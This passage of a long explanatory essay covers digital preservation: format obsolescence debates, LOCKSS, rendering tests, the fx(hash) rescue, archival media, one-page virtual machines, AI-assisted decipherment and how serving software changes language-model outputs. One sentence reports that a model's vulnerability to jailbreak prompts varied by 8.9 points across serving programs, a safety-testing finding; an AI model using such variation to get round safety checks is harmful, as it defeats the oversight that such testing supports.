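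Two studies supported him. Matt Holden of INA, the French broadcasting archive, tested audio and video formats from the early web, which experts had considered the most likely to become obsolete. According to CLOCKSS's summary of his results, hardly any had become unreadable 15 years later. *Formats Over Time* (2012) examined archived UK websites and reported, according to the abstract quoted by Price (2012) in *Conference Paper*, that software obsolescence is rare on the web and that "network effects" seem to protect formats. A network effect arises when something becomes more useful as more people use it. Browser makers lose more by dropping a format that many pages use.

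People kept proposing counterexamples. In 2012 the news site The Register reported that a patient, Andrew Brown, had asked to see an eight-year-old heart scan. Worcestershire Royal Hospital still had the file, but its computers could no longer read it, and recreating the image would cost a couple of thousand pounds. Rosenthal replied that the case was not as simple as it looked, but at that price the file was still no use to Brown.

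Flash is a better candidate. Animators and game designers used it widely on the web for two decades, until browser makers removed support for it around the end of 2020. The LOCKSS team had written that a web format becomes obsolete when browsers drop it, and by that definition Flash became obsolete. But the Internet Archive had already put many Flash animations back online, using an emulator that runs inside the reader's browser, and Rosenthal wrote about this under the title "I Rest My Case". By his own test, practical access, he had a point. Still, somebody had to write the emulator, and emulation is what Rothenberg had recommended.

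### Converting a file only when somebody asks for it

The design of LOCKSS follows Rosenthal's economic argument. A LOCKSS box keeps the original bits and doesn't convert anything in advance. When a browser requests a page, it also sends a list of the formats it can handle. If the stored format isn't on the list, the software looks for a chain of converters from that format to one the browser accepts. It makes a temporary copy in the new format, sends it to the reader and discards it.

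Archives that convert everything in advance generally keep the originals, so they pay to store two versions of files that few people ever open. Under the LOCKSS plan, an archive stores only the original. A poor conversion also does no lasting harm, because the next reader's copy is made from the original.

The team demonstrated this in 2005 and then paused the work. CLOCKSS would convert files only when it released a publication. By about 2014 the engineers thought that emulation in the browser might be the better choice once a web format became obsolete.

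The LOCKSS plan depends on somebody noticing that a format is becoming unreadable. A browser's list shows only which formats it can open, so if the browser opens an old file but displays it wrongly, the LOCKSS software won't convert the file.

### Readable for an expert, unreadable for everyone else

In *Format Obsolescence and Sustainable Access*, Andy Jackson, who worked at the British Library, agreed that a format isn't obsolete while any commercial or open-source program can read it, but he thought this was a poor measure of the problem. The library has to serve the general public, and Jackson wrote that he could download source code and turn it into a working program, but most of the library's readers could not. When an archive says a file is readable, it may mean only that a programmer could read it.

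Most items in the library's digital collections were in formats such as PDF and TIFF. Jackson didn't consider those formats at risk on any timescale he could predict, but he worried about the rest. Publishers have to deposit their work by law, so the library can't choose what it receives. Few items were in any one unusual format, but together these formats made up a lot of content, and an item in a rare format was as likely to be valuable as one in a common format.

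Supporting a format costs money because staff have to find a suitable program, test it on real files and provide it to readers. Jackson wrote that a format too rare to justify this expense becomes obsolete "at the institutional level", even if a specialist elsewhere can still open it. Brown's heart scan fits this description.

Rosenthal's challenge excludes rare formats, so it doesn't apply to this problem. He may be right about nearly every file on the web, but an archive could still have thousands of files that its readers can't use.

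Jackson therefore thought early conversion was sometimes useful. The recordings people contributed to the library's UK Sound Map came mostly from mobile phones and in many formats, some of them already unreliable. He proposed converting them all to Broadcast Wave, which the library already used for sound. Staff would then have only one format to support, and the collection was small enough that they could keep the originals too.

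Choosing a new format is harder for text documents. The University of Michigan Library's *How We Chose PDF/A-2u* reports that two candidate formats, RTF and ODT, displayed differently from one program to another, and that HTML and EPUB didn't preserve page layout. The library chose a version of PDF made for archiving, which fixes the appearance of each page. That suits a letter, but a spreadsheet saved as a PDF loses its formulas, as Rothenberg had warned.

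### "Rendering Matters": the same file in four programs

In 2011 Archives New Zealand tested whether a change of hardware or software alters the information that users see in old office files, as the summary on Digital Scholarship explains. According to Open Planets Foundation's *Digital Preservation Research Activities and Open Questions at Archives New Zealand*, the archive wanted evidence for choosing between migration and emulation. Its staff opened about 100 old files in the original software on old hardware, then in three newer office programs and in the original software under emulation, and compared the results.

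One of the files was a report on tree growth, written in WordPerfect 7, with a diagram labelling the properties of a tree at different stages of its life. On the photo site Flickr, ecochrane, in *Figure 31*, described how the diagram came out:

| Program | Diagram compared with the original |
|---|---|
| WordPerfect X5 | Virtually identical |
| Microsoft Word 2007 | Some information missing, and some altered in a way that may affect the meaning |
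| LibreOffice Writer 3.3.0 | Almost all the information missing |

All three programs opened the file, so a survey that only checked whether files open would have counted three successes. The Word version is arguably the most dangerous because readers would see a diagram and might well believe it, whereas readers of the LibreOffice version would probably suspect that something was missing.

Euan Cochrane later moved to Yale University Library, where he opened another file from the test, made with Microsoft Works, in a recent version of Microsoft Word. Cochrane (2018) reports that the formatting changed, the document became much longer, and new information appeared.

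Cochrane, Rechert and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Universal Virtual Interactor (UVI) for Digital Objects*, take the New Zealand results as proof that archives need to offer original software. The examples show that a file can open and still mislead, but not how common this is across an archive's collection. They also date quickly, since LibreOffice's developers have improved it since version 3.3.0 came out in 2011.

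### A spreadsheet that reads the wrong column

In 2014 Johan van der Knijff, a Dutch preservation researcher, tried to open some spreadsheets he had made in 1996 with Quattro Pro for DOS. Neither Excel nor LibreOffice could read them. The latest Quattro Pro, a direct descendant of the original program, opened them but got a chart and some other details wrong. He suggested that the format might really be close to obsolete.

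He tried again in *Quattro Pro for DOS revisited* (2025). By then LibreOffice could open all of his files, and it drew the chart better than the newer Quattro Pro had. He knew of no other format that had been effectively obsolete ten years earlier but no longer was.

To check the contents, he ran the original program in an emulator and compared the screens. Simple sheets of numbers and text matched, apart from details such as the date format. A sheet that looked up soil data in a second file caused trouble.

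One formula looked up a value in column 6 of a table. Quattro Pro numbers columns from 0, so column 6 is the seventh column, soil depth, and the correct result is 30. LibreOffice numbers them from 1, so it read the sixth column, soil type, and returned the text "sal". Another cell showed 3133.03 instead of the letter "c".

These mistakes are easy to spot because a word has replaced a number or the other way round. If the neighbouring column had held another plausible number, such as the depth in a different year, nobody would have had reason to doubt the value.

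LibreOffice also hid the problem for a while. Quattro Pro saves the last result of each formula alongside the formula. When van der Knijff first opened the file, LibreOffice showed the saved numbers, which were correct, but couldn't read the saved text. In a test file he made to study the problem, LibreOffice seems to have recalculated only the cells with text in them, so correct old values appeared next to wrong new ones. When he made LibreOffice recalculate the whole sheet, the correct numbers disappeared too.

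He reported the faults to LibreOffice's developers and suggested that the program should alert users when it can't read a saved value, instead of just calculating a new one. He doubted that the developers could, or even should, fix the column numbering. LibreOffice supports many old spreadsheet formats, each with its own functions, so he thought there were probably many similar mismatches. He warned that if an archive had converted these files and discarded the originals, anyone who later found an error would have had almost no chance of tracing it.

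Van der Knijff nevertheless thinks the case supports Rosenthal's claim that open-source readers protect formats. These readers do keep files openable, but he could tell that the values were wrong only because he could still run the original program in an emulator, which is Rothenberg's method.

The formula's bits were the same as in 1996, but a counting rule had changed. The file didn't contain the rule because every copy of the program followed it in 1996. An AI system's stored goal could go wrong in the same way if it referred to something elsewhere in the system, such as an entry in a list. New software might read the neighbouring entry instead, even though the goal's checksum still matched.

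### Genes that turn into dates

Software can misread new data as well as old. Excel automatically converts typed or imported text that looks like a date into one. If a biologist enters the human gene symbols SEPT2 and MARCH1, Excel changes them to 2 September and 1 March. It then saves the dates in place of the symbols, so an archive that later received the file would preserve the wrong content.

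In 2016 Mark Ziemann and two colleagues in Melbourne reported how often Excel had converted gene names in files published with scientific papers. They searched the Excel files that accompanied papers in 18 journals between 2005 and 2015. Of 3,597 papers with lists of genes, 704, or about one in five, contained converted names. Their authors, reviewers and editors had evidently not noticed.

Biologists had known about the problem for more than ten years by then, but warnings didn't stop it. The committee that approves human gene names eventually renamed the affected genes. By 2020 SEPT2 had become SEPTIN2, and MARCH1 had become MARCHF1. In 2023 Microsoft added a setting to switch off the conversion. Renaming the genes protects new files, but anyone who finds "2-Sep" in an old list still has to work out what it used to be, and readers of older papers now need to know both sets of names.

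### Emulation reaches the reader's browser

For years, archivists' main objection to emulation was that ordinary readers couldn't set it up. Rosenthal (2015), in *Emulation & Virtualization as Preservation Strategies*, found that this had largely changed. He describes a University of Freiburg service that runs emulators on rented computers. When a reader clicks a link to a CD-ROM such as *Chop Suey*, the service finds a free machine, which can take up to 90 seconds, and starts an emulated 1990s Macintosh inside an ordinary web page.

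Rosenthal still didn't think emulation could replace migration. It cost more per item, mainly because somebody had to install and describe the old software. Archives often had no clear legal right to offer that software to the public. He also thought recent material would be harder to emulate than old material. Many newer games, for example, need a graphics processor and were unusable on the general-purpose emulated display he examined. Archives already lacked the money to collect most of what they wanted, and he worried that spending more on emulation would leave even less for collecting.

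Yale's project, which Cochrane and colleagues describe, tries to reduce the cost by sharing the work. Staff set up an emulated computer with an operating system and an application once, and all the libraries in the network can use it. One machine with Windows 98 and Office 97 can open a very large number of files. To save storage, each further set-up records only how it differs from an existing one. The project planned to prepare at least 3,000 set-ups.

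Yale also wants to choose the right software for each file automatically. Its system identifies the format, looks for dates in the file and checks which programs were popular at the time. But the dates are often wrong, and the format may not be enough to identify the right program. Excel 2007 and OpenOffice both saved spreadsheets in the OpenDocument format, for example, but they wrote formulas differently, and by most accounts Excel complied with the standard as written. Whoever sets up the emulated machine also has to choose a screen resolution, a language and regional settings, all of which can change what a reader sees.

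Emulation can also help with migration, because a script can open a file in its original program and use that program's "save as" command to write it in a newer format. This avoids relying on another company's guess about the old format, although the quality of the result is limited by the old program's export function.

CLIR's *An Overview of Emulation as a Preservation Method* describes emulation as a growing practice in libraries, archives, museums and galleries. Rosenthal's main position has changed little. In April 2025, in a tribute to Clifford Lynch written with Victoria Reich, he was still discussing what they called the long-running controversy over how to preserve digital information. But in his 2009 slides he had already described a problem he considered harder than old formats. Web pages were becoming services assembled from many sources as the reader watches, and he didn't know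 what it would mean to preserve one.

### fx(hash): saving 28,193 programs

The online platform fx(hash) went bankrupt and shut down on 17 August 2026, and its large collection of generative art suddenly needed rescuing. In generative art, the artist writes a program and the program draws the picture. Baudry, Bezklynska and Monperrus (2026) describe in *fx(hash)* how they saved the programs.

Each program chooses features such as colours or shapes at random, so it can produce a huge number of different pictures. The choices depend on a starting value called a seed, and the same seed should always produce the same picture. A collector ran a program until it produced a picture they liked, then bought that picture as an "edition". The platform recorded the owner and the seed on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers copy and nobody can alter unnoticed.

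For most of the programs, the blockchain held only an address, because storing data there is expensive. The files were usually on a peer-to-peer storage network called IPFS. An IPFS address is a hash of the content, so anybody who retrieves a file can check that it is the right one. But a file stays available only while somebody stores it, and fx(hash) had been paying a company to do that. Once the payments stopped, collectors could have lost the ability to display works that the blockchain permanently recorded as theirs.

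Somebody with a program but no seed gets new random pictures, and somebody with a seed but no program gets nothing. So Baudry and colleagues collected both. They also had to account for every program that the platform had registered:

| | Number |
|---|---|
| Programs registered | 28,372 |
| Not saved because nobody had ever bought an edition | 176 |
| Not saved because the code was only on fx(hash)'s own servers | 3 |
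| Programs saved | 28,193 |
| Editions sold | 2,705,350 |
| Seeds saved | 2,704,817 |

They saved 99.4% of the programs, in 640,178 files, and put them in Software Heritage, a non-profit archive of source code. They then recomputed the hash of each program's files and compared it with the address on the blockchain. The two matched exactly for 27,782 programs, and for another 46 after they put back a folder that the artist had originally included. A further 47 had the right files but differed in details such as permissions. The last 318 had ordinary web addresses with no hash, so they could not be checked this way.

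This rescue preserved the bits about as well as any could, but some of the artworks may not work because the artists did not always upload everything their programs used. Baudry and colleagues checked the opening page of each artwork and found that 1,115, or about 4%, load something from another server when they start. Most fetch a shared library of JavaScript code, and some fetch fonts or drawings. If the server closes or changes the file, the artwork may fail. Eleven load files from cdn.rawgit.com, which has already shut down.

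The true number is probably higher, because the search covered only the opening pages and a program can also request files from deeper in its code. Some artworks depend on live information, such as train traffic messages, which an archive can't save in advance. Others need particular features of a browser or a graphics processor. The programs also relied on the platform's web page to pass them the seed and other settings in a certain way. fx(hash) no longer runs that page, so anyone who wants to show the saved editions has to work out what it did and imitate it.

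Rosenthal's theory fits these artworks well. They consist mainly of HTML, JavaScript, images and sound, all of which current browsers still support. The known failures come from a closed website rather than an obsolete format. Baudry and colleagues also mention that many older artworks survived the end of Flash because people rewrote them in HTML and JavaScript, a form of migration to the web's most popular formats.

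Rothenberg's description of a document fits the artworks even better, since each one really is a program and the picture exists only when it runs. If browsers change, an archive could emulate a computer from 2022 with a browser of that year. But the emulated browser would still request the same files from the same missing servers, so the archive would also have to save those files and supply them to the browser. Works that draw with a graphics processor would also face the difficulty Rosenthal described in 2015.

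The next step is to run all 28,193 programs and record what each one requests, so that archivists can collect the missing pieces while most of the servers still exist. Crashes will be easy to find, but a program that runs normally and draws the wrong picture will be harder to detect unless somebody has kept an image of the edition the collector chose.

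## Archives made for readers who share none of our technology

The fx(hash) artworks need a web browser, and the emulators that libraries run need a modern computer. Some archives plan for readers who may have neither. They store instructions for rebuilding the interpreter alongside the data, so that someone could use the archive in a thousand years. Engineers have found very durable materials and designed very simple machines for this purpose, but the instructions always begin with something the reader must be able to read.

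### Film in an Arctic mine and plates of glass

On 2 February 2020 GitHub, whose website hosts much of the world's open-source code, copied every active public project. GitHub's *If you don’t make it beautiful, it’s for sure doomed* reports that the copy fills 188 reels of hardened archival film, which the company expects to last 1,000 years. The reels are in a disused coal mine on the Arctic archipelago of Svalbard. According to GitHub, the store lies 250 metres deep in the permafrost, and an international treaty keeps the islands demilitarised.

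GitHub compressed most of the code and encoded it as patterns of tiny squares, similar to QR codes. PC Gamer's *GitHub has a copy of every open source project in its database* quotes a warning that people could in theory read the film without a computer, but that this would be "very tedious and difficult". So the vault also holds the Tech Tree, a collection of works on computers, software and the technologies behind them. It is stored as ordinary text, neither compressed nor encoded, and GitHub hopes it would help people who had lost computers to build them again. They would also need factories, and someone would have to tell them that the vault exists.

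Glass may last even longer. Microsoft's Project Silica uses extremely short laser pulses to write tiny marks inside a glass plate, in up to 301 layers. *Laser writing in glass for dense, fast and efficient archival data storage*, the project's paper in Nature, reports that a plate 12 centimetres square and 2 millimetres thick holds 4.8 terabytes. One beam writes 25.6 million bits a second, so filling the plate would take about 17 days. The team estimates that the data would last more than 10,000 years, but this is extrapolated from accelerated ageing tests on borosilicate, a cheaper glass, much as reliability figures for disk drives are extrapolated. In slides for the Library of Congress, Project Silica (2026) puts the capacity of a borosilicate plate at 2 terabytes. It also says that the research finished in 2025 and that a commercial product now depends only on the laser.

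Microsoft's *sealed in glass* explains that nobody can change the data once it is in the glass, and that the company's AI software helps decode it. Anyone who dug up a plate in 5,000 years would need that software or a substitute, and the software won't last nearly as long as the glass.

Simpler patterns, such as QR codes, help only a little. In *Encoding Software for Perpetuity*, Noever (2025) fit about 0.1% of the Apollo 11 landing program into one QR code, which a phone can scan and display. He admits that the method depends on QR codes and the web language JavaScript, both of which may become obsolete.

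### Raymond Lorie's universal computer

In 2001 Raymond Lorie of IBM proposed storing a decoder with the data. For each format, an archive would keep a small program that could extract a file's contents and return them in a form people can understand. For a photograph, that might be the width, the height and a labelled list of colours. Lorie wanted archivists to write these programs for an imaginary machine, the Universal Virtual Computer (UVC). Future readers could run every decoder in the archive after writing only one new program, an emulator of the UVC. Logica had used a similar method for the Domesday software.

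The Universal Virtual Computer (UVC) would save a lot of work if it succeeds. Suppose an archive has 100 formats and computers change completely ten times. Programmers would have to write 100 decoders and ten emulators with the UVC, instead of 1,000 decoders without it.

Lorie made the UVC as general as he could, with an unlimited number of registers (places to hold a number during a calculation), each of any length. Nguyen and Kay (2015), in *The cuneiform tablets of 2015*, objected that the UVC took dozens of pages to specify and would probably take weeks to build. Sitaker (2018), in *Bootstrapping instruction set*, points out that real computers have limits, so anyone who builds a machine specified as unlimited has to choose some. A program that ran on the archivist's version might then fail on an archaeologist's for no obvious reason.

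Rosenthal objected on practical grounds that only archivists wanted a Universal Virtual Computer (UVC), so the project couldn't benefit from the emulators that game enthusiasts and hardware companies were already writing. He thought the project had spent money that could have made those emulators easier to use.

### Nguyen and Kay's one-page machine

Long Tien Nguyen and Alan Kay, a pioneer of personal computing, wanted a machine that a future programmer could build as "a fun afternoon hack". Their design, Chifir, has 15 instructions, and its description fits on one page.

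Chifir's memory is a row of numbered cells, each holding a 32-bit number. An instruction takes up four cells. The first holds a number from 1 to 15 that identifies the operation, and the other three hold cell addresses, called A, B and C. Instruction 7, for example, adds the numbers in cells B and C and puts the result in cell A. Instruction 1 is a jump, which makes the machine continue from the address stored in cell A. Other instructions subtract, multiply, divide, compare, copy, update the screen or wait for a key.

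To preserve software from an old computer, an archivist writes an emulator of that computer in Chifir instructions and stores it with the software. Nguyen and Kay's example was Smalltalk-72, a programming system that ran on the Xerox Alto in the 1970s. They also planned to include the emulator's source code, so that readers could study the old computer as well as use it.

### One letter, from the film to the screen

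The sizes in the table come from Cuneiforth, a hobbyist's puzzle that runs the programming language Forth on a machine like Chifir. An archive using this method to keep a letter from a 1970s office computer would probably need more space, because it would have to store a word processor and its emulator.

| Step | What the archive supplies | What the reader must already know |
|---|---|---|
| See the marks | Film covered in microscopic light and dark dots | That the dots are a record, and how to magnify them |
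| Learn the decoding rules | A label in plain words, explaining that the first 350,208 dots form a picture 684 dots wide and 512 high | The language of the label and its way of writing numbers |
| Build the machine | The picture, which is a page describing the 15 instructions | The same language, some mathematical notation, and how to program a computer |
| Run the program | The remaining dots, which stand for 43,249 numbers of 32 bits each | What the program ought to do, in order to notice mistakes |
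| Read the letter | Text on a screen | The language of the letter, and enough about the writer's world to follow it |

Copying the picture by hand takes more patience than knowledge. At one dot a second, it would take four days without sleep, and copying the program would take another 16. A camera and a computer would make the work much easier, and the reader needs a computer anyway to build the machine on.

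Running the program depends on small conventions, such as whether cells are numbered from 0 or 1. Cuneiforth's program begins with the numbers 1, 2, 43,198 and 0. The 1 is the jump instruction, and the 2 means that the address to jump to is in cell 2. If the cells are numbered from 0, cell 2 holds 43,198 and the program starts correctly. If a reader numbers them from 1, as LibreOffice numbers spreadsheet columns, cell 2 holds 2 and the machine immediately jumps to the wrong address.

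link2xt (2026), in *Implementing Cuneiforth VM with Sixel graphics in Zig 0.16.0*, describes rebuilding the machine from its page. Most of it was easy, but the page contained a mistake. It said that instruction 2, which jumps only if a certain cell holds zero, never moves the machine on to the next instruction. Followed literally, the machine would repeat that instruction for ever whenever the cell held anything else. The programmer also had to translate the codes for the Enter and Backspace keys, because a modern terminal sends different ones.

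The page also left out what happens when a result is too big for a cell. The product of 100,000 and 100,000 is 10 billion, but a cell can hold at most 4,294,967,295. link2xt's machine keeps the lowest 32 bits, which gives 1,410,065,408. Another builder might cap the result at the maximum, and a program could then behave differently on the two machines. Sitaker had considered Chifir's original description clear on this point, so the hobbyist may have omitted the detail when rewriting the description.

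Sitaker's attempt supports the claim that Chifir can be implemented in an afternoon. The processor took 32 minutes and 71 lines of code, and the display took 28 minutes more. But the first test program, a single instruction long, contained a mistake and exposed another in the implementation. Sitaker considers the lack of test cases a fatal flaw in Chifir for general use, because an archaeologist, unlike the Domesday volunteers, would have no working machine for comparison. Nguyen and Kay did suggest including tests that run when the system starts, which would catch many such errors.

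These rebuilds show that today's programmers can build such a machine from a page. When the page was wrong or left something out, both builders could rely on knowing what a computer normally does, which a reader from outside our tradition might not know. The original demonstration also seems to have stalled. Sitaker could find no sign that anyone had released the Smalltalk-72 program. In *Virtual Machines and One Page Computing*, a discussion among old-computer enthusiasts, one user looked for anybody running it and found nobody. Another pointed out that Chifir has no mouse, and Smalltalk-72 is hardly usable without one.

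### Simpler machines need longer programs

Designers can make the machine even simpler. Cable (2025) won a prize in a contest for obscure C programs with a 366-byte virtual machine that has one instruction. The instruction subtracts the number in one cell from the number in another, and jumps if the result is zero or less. To add X to Y, the program subtracts X from a cell that holds 0, which leaves −X, and then subtracts −X from Y.

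The machine runs Linux and the game Doom, but only because Adrian Cable adapted Linux to it and wrote a compiler that turns ordinary programs into long series of subtractions. He says that an anthropologist in 1,000 years could rebuild the machine in under an hour from instructions on a napkin, without knowing anything about today's computers. That seems optimistic, because the instructions would also have to cover the machine's clock, screen and keyboard, and how it represents negative numbers. The 32 bits that stand for −1 could equally stand for 4,294,967,295.

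In *Archiving Programs for the Future*, Binun, Dolev and Li combine a one-instruction machine with an error-correcting code, so that one design both protects the bits and provides a machine to run them. An AI system could likewise store its goal with a full description of the software that interprets it, though something would still have to read that description.

Records that people can read without a computer can still lose their meaning. *Permanent Data Encoding (PDE)* (Tsuyuki, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes short codes that people can read from paper with a dictionary. The line "p02 j1 tn a11" means "The woman sat." The dictionary would be on a blockchain so that nobody could alter a definition, but readers without electricity couldn't look one up. Writers could also still use a code in a new sense. In the paper's own examples, a03 means "throw" in one place and "walk" in another.

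### Linear B recorded Greek, and Linear A did not

Archaeologists have texts from people who shared none of our technology. From about 1800 BC, scribes on Crete wrote in a script now called Linear A. Mainland Greeks conquered the island in about 1450 BC and adapted the signs to write Greek, in a script now called Linear B. Most signs in both scripts stand for syllables.

Alice Kober, a professor at Brooklyn College, and Michael Ventris, an architect, studied Linear B when nobody had a translation of any text in it. They worked from patterns, such as which signs tended to begin words and how word endings changed. In 1952 Ventris identified the language as Greek. Scholars knew later forms of Greek, so they could check his readings against its words and grammar.

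Linear A shares about 60 syllable signs with Linear B, so scholars can guess how much of it was pronounced, but they still can't understand it. They are like the reader who has correctly decoded the number 12.14 but doesn't know what it measures. Arithmetic helps with a few words. On some tablets the word transcribed as *ku-ro* stands beside the sum of the numbers above it, so it presumably means "total", but most words can't be checked this way. Stuff South Africa's *Cracking the code* (2026) explains that every ancient language deciphered so far needed an anchor, usually a text in two languages or a known relative.

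In June 2026, Tom Di Mino, an AI engineer and amateur linguist, announced his theory that Linear A records an extinct Semitic language close to Hebrew, according to AI Clambake's *AI Engineer Claims to Have Cracked Linear A* (2026). He used Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code to write scripts that search the known inscriptions. His argument starts from a prayer that appears at five sanctuaries. If an unknown sign in its first word is "na", the word resembles a Semitic root meaning "to dwell". He has since translated 408 terms.

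The blogger, who knows Di Mino socially, wrote that experts at Rutgers and Cambridge were reviewing the work. Choosing a sound for one sign can easily make one word fit. The work would be much more convincing if the same sounds also made sense of inscriptions Di Mino hadn't used to work them out.

In December an article by Altuntaş (2026) on the news site Arkeonews still called the Minoan language of Crete lost. The article reports that Brent Davis of the University of Melbourne assigned trial sounds to all 45 signs on the Phaistos Disk, an inscription from the island, and found that the text could resemble Linear A, the Minoan script, in structure. If he is right, the disk is another text in a language that scholars can't read.

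### Ciphers that AI solved in 2026

A cipher in a known language is a very different problem. In September 2026 the engineer Carter Church gave OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra an image of a coded letter from 1809, which Napoleon's stepson Eugène had sent to Marshal Marmont on the emperor's orders. The News International's *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours* (2026) reports that the image was a blurry reproduction from a 1969 French army journal, and that the model transcribed the marks and broke the code. The letter gives the positions of French and allied troops.

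People using AI have solved dozens of ciphers. Satoshi Tomokiyo, a Japanese patent engineer who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, told the news agency AFP that they had cracked most of the list since mid-September (*‘Mixed feelings’*, The Straits Times, 2026). He expects some ciphers to remain unsolved for years because there is too little relevant material to work from.

In Live Science's *AI decodes 217-year-old secret letter ordered by Napoleon*, Church calls the solution "mechanically testable" because a wrong key would have essentially no chance of producing a coherent letter that fits the history. A calculation based on Claude Shannon's work in the 1940s shows why. A simple cipher that swaps each letter of the alphabet for another has about 4 × 10²⁶ possible keys. Only about 2.8ⁿ of the 26ⁿ possible strings of n letters read like English, so a wrong key has a probability of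 about (2.8/26)ⁿ of producing one that does. With a ten-letter message, an enormous number of wrong keys would produce English-like text. The expected number falls to one at about 28 letters and is far below one in a billion at 50. Napoleon's cipher also used symbols and numbers, so testing a key would require a longer text, but Church had two dozen lines.

Solutions to short ciphers are harder to confirm because there is little text to test them on. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher*, reported that an Anthropic model had solved a two-line, 370-year-old cipher in 44 minutes, but the first commenter linked to a claimed refutation.

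The calculation works only for somebody who knows what English looks like. If the language is unknown, almost any result might be a sentence. The script of the Indus civilisation, in what is now Pakistan and northwest India, poses this problem. Its inscriptions are typically about five signs long, and nobody knows what language they record. Some scholars doubt that they record a language at all.

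National Geographic's *Has Indus Script Really Been Cracked?* (2026) describes a claim that the data scientist Siva Raj made on 24 November. Working with Claude, he assumed that most signs stand for whole words and that many seals carry names and titles. Claude identified what each sign might depict, found the matching words in Old Tamil, Sanskrit and Munda, and judged that Old Tamil gave the best names. Raj said he could read nearly two-thirds of the inscriptions. He had also tested the method on seals whose signs had been scrambled. A critic, Harsha Garlapati, then ran the same code with Japanese and got a reading of a seal that Raj had read in Tamil.

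A hypothetical seal with five signs, each of which could stand for any of ten words, would have 100,000 possible readings, and some would sound like names in almost any language. Raj scrambled the seals to test whether the order of the signs mattered, while the Japanese test checked whether the method could reject a language that was almost certainly wrong.

Readers who know a language can make sense of badly damaged text. AFP reports that researchers in Italy have virtually unrolled a whole Herculaneum scroll that Vesuvius turned to charcoal in AD 79, and found a treatise on ethics. At Notre-Dame in Paris, an AI system has transcribed 14,600 pages of Latin records and got between 88% and 94% of the characters right. An archive would reject a file with that many errors, yet historians have used the transcriptions to learn about the cathedral's staff and its care of abandoned children. Scholars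 still can't read Linear A, even from photographs that reproduce every sign correctly, because they don't know the language.

Anyone decoding an undocumented file format relies on the same kind of check. Adrian Pearce could tell that he had decoded the text in the Domesday files correctly because it came out in English. A stranger would have found it much harder to check a reading of JADE's files, because columns of numbers still look like columns of numbers when they are decoded wrongly.

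## AI model files and written rules: the same data, different behaviour

An AI model file is also mostly columns of numbers. If an AI system's goal is somewhere among them, keeping the goal means keeping the file and everything that turns it into behaviour. Companies already run copies of the same model on different hardware and software, and engineers have measured how much the behaviour changes between them.

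### From stored weights to a sentence

A large language model is a neural network, which is in effect one very long calculation. The weights are the fixed numbers in that calculation, and developers set them by training the network on examples. Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has a trillion weights, according to *Born To Be Agentic*. At two bytes each, they would take up two terabytes.

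The weights do nothing until a program uses them. To answer a question, the serving software works through these steps:

1. A prompt template lays out the question in the way the model saw in training, with markers that show who is speaking. It also inserts the operator's standing instructions, known as the system prompt.
2. A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up each token's number in a table.
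3. The software runs the calculation on those numbers and gets a probability for every token that could come next.
4. It picks one. At a "temperature" of zero it always takes the likeliest token, and higher temperatures leave more to chance.
5. It adds that token to the text and goes back to step 3.

Developers usually publish the tokenizer and template as small files alongside the weights. Other people often write the serving software, and whoever runs it can choose the temperature and the system prompt.

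If the tokenizer's table slipped by one row, every token would get its neighbour's number and the model would receive a different text. Users would notice at once because the answers would be nonsense, but smaller mistakes are harder to spot.

### A thousand answers about Richard Feynman

Even at temperature zero, which should make its answers repeatable, an AI model often answers the same question differently because of rounding. A computer that kept only three significant digits would add 4 to 1,230, get 1,234, and round that back to 1,230. Adding another 4 would give 1,230 again. If it added the two 4s first, it would get 8, then 1,238, which it would round to 1,240. Real computers keep more digits, but the order of the additions still affects the last ones.

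Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the software chooses an order of addition to suit the batch size. One person's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an open model 1,000 times at temperature zero and getting 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are correct, but each later token depends on the earlier ones, so the texts diverged further.

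The engineers then rewrote the software so that it always added in the same order, and all 1,000 texts came out identical. The new version was slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 in a speed test on a smaller model. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes building the same idea into SGLang, a widely used serving program. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (November 2026) looks at whether extra training can make a model's first choice of token harder to overturn.

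Changing the machine can also change the results of a model's calculations. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models at temperature zero on 12 set-ups, which combined two types of graphics processor (GPU), two numbers of GPUs and three batch sizes. One model's answers diverged at a choice between "know" and "have". It gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% on one set-up, but gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64% on another, so the software picked "have" there instead.

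The effect was largest in models that write out long reasoning before they answer. One such model's accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the 12 set-ups with a common 16-bit number format, but didn't vary at all with 32-bit numbers. Nine points is only about three of the competition's 30 questions, and on a set of 500 problems the same model's standard deviation was about one point.

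### The same weights in different programs

Serving programs also differ in ways that have little to do with rounding. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, ran five open models in six programs. They kept the weights, prompts and hardware the same, set the temperature to zero and sent one request at a time. The biggest gap was on school mathematics problems, where a small DeepSeek model got 78.47% right in the reference program and 61.87% in Ollama. The two programs' answers differed on more than a quarter of the questions.

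Ollama uses a converted copy of the weights, but the conversion probably isn't the main cause of the gap, because another program, llama.cpp, uses the same converted format and scored 78.24%. Pape and colleagues trace the differences they found partly to default settings, which users could correct, and partly to numerical drift from the optimisations that make each program fast. Changing the program had little effect on some models. Qwen3 30B's scores on the same problems stayed within a tenth of a point.

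The DeepSeek model's vulnerability to prompts designed to defeat its safety training also varied between programs, by 8.9 percentage points. A developer who tests a model's safety in one program can't assume the result holds in another.

Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues (2026), in *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect*, isolated the effect of the prompt by adding LangChain, software that prepares prompts, while keeping the weights and the program doing the calculation the same. This shifted one model's scores by an average of 4.9 points out of 100 and another's by 0.2. The models were very small, with about a billion weights, so the figures may not carry over to larger ones.

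People who use an open model over the internet rarely know which program is running it. *Token Arena* (2026) compared 19 services offering the same OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120B, and found that their scores on a mathematics competition differed by up to 9.5 points. Some services compress the weights to save money, so not all of that difference comes from the software. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) concludes that a model's name isn't enough to identify what a customer is using.

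### How a missing marker disabled Kimi K2's tools

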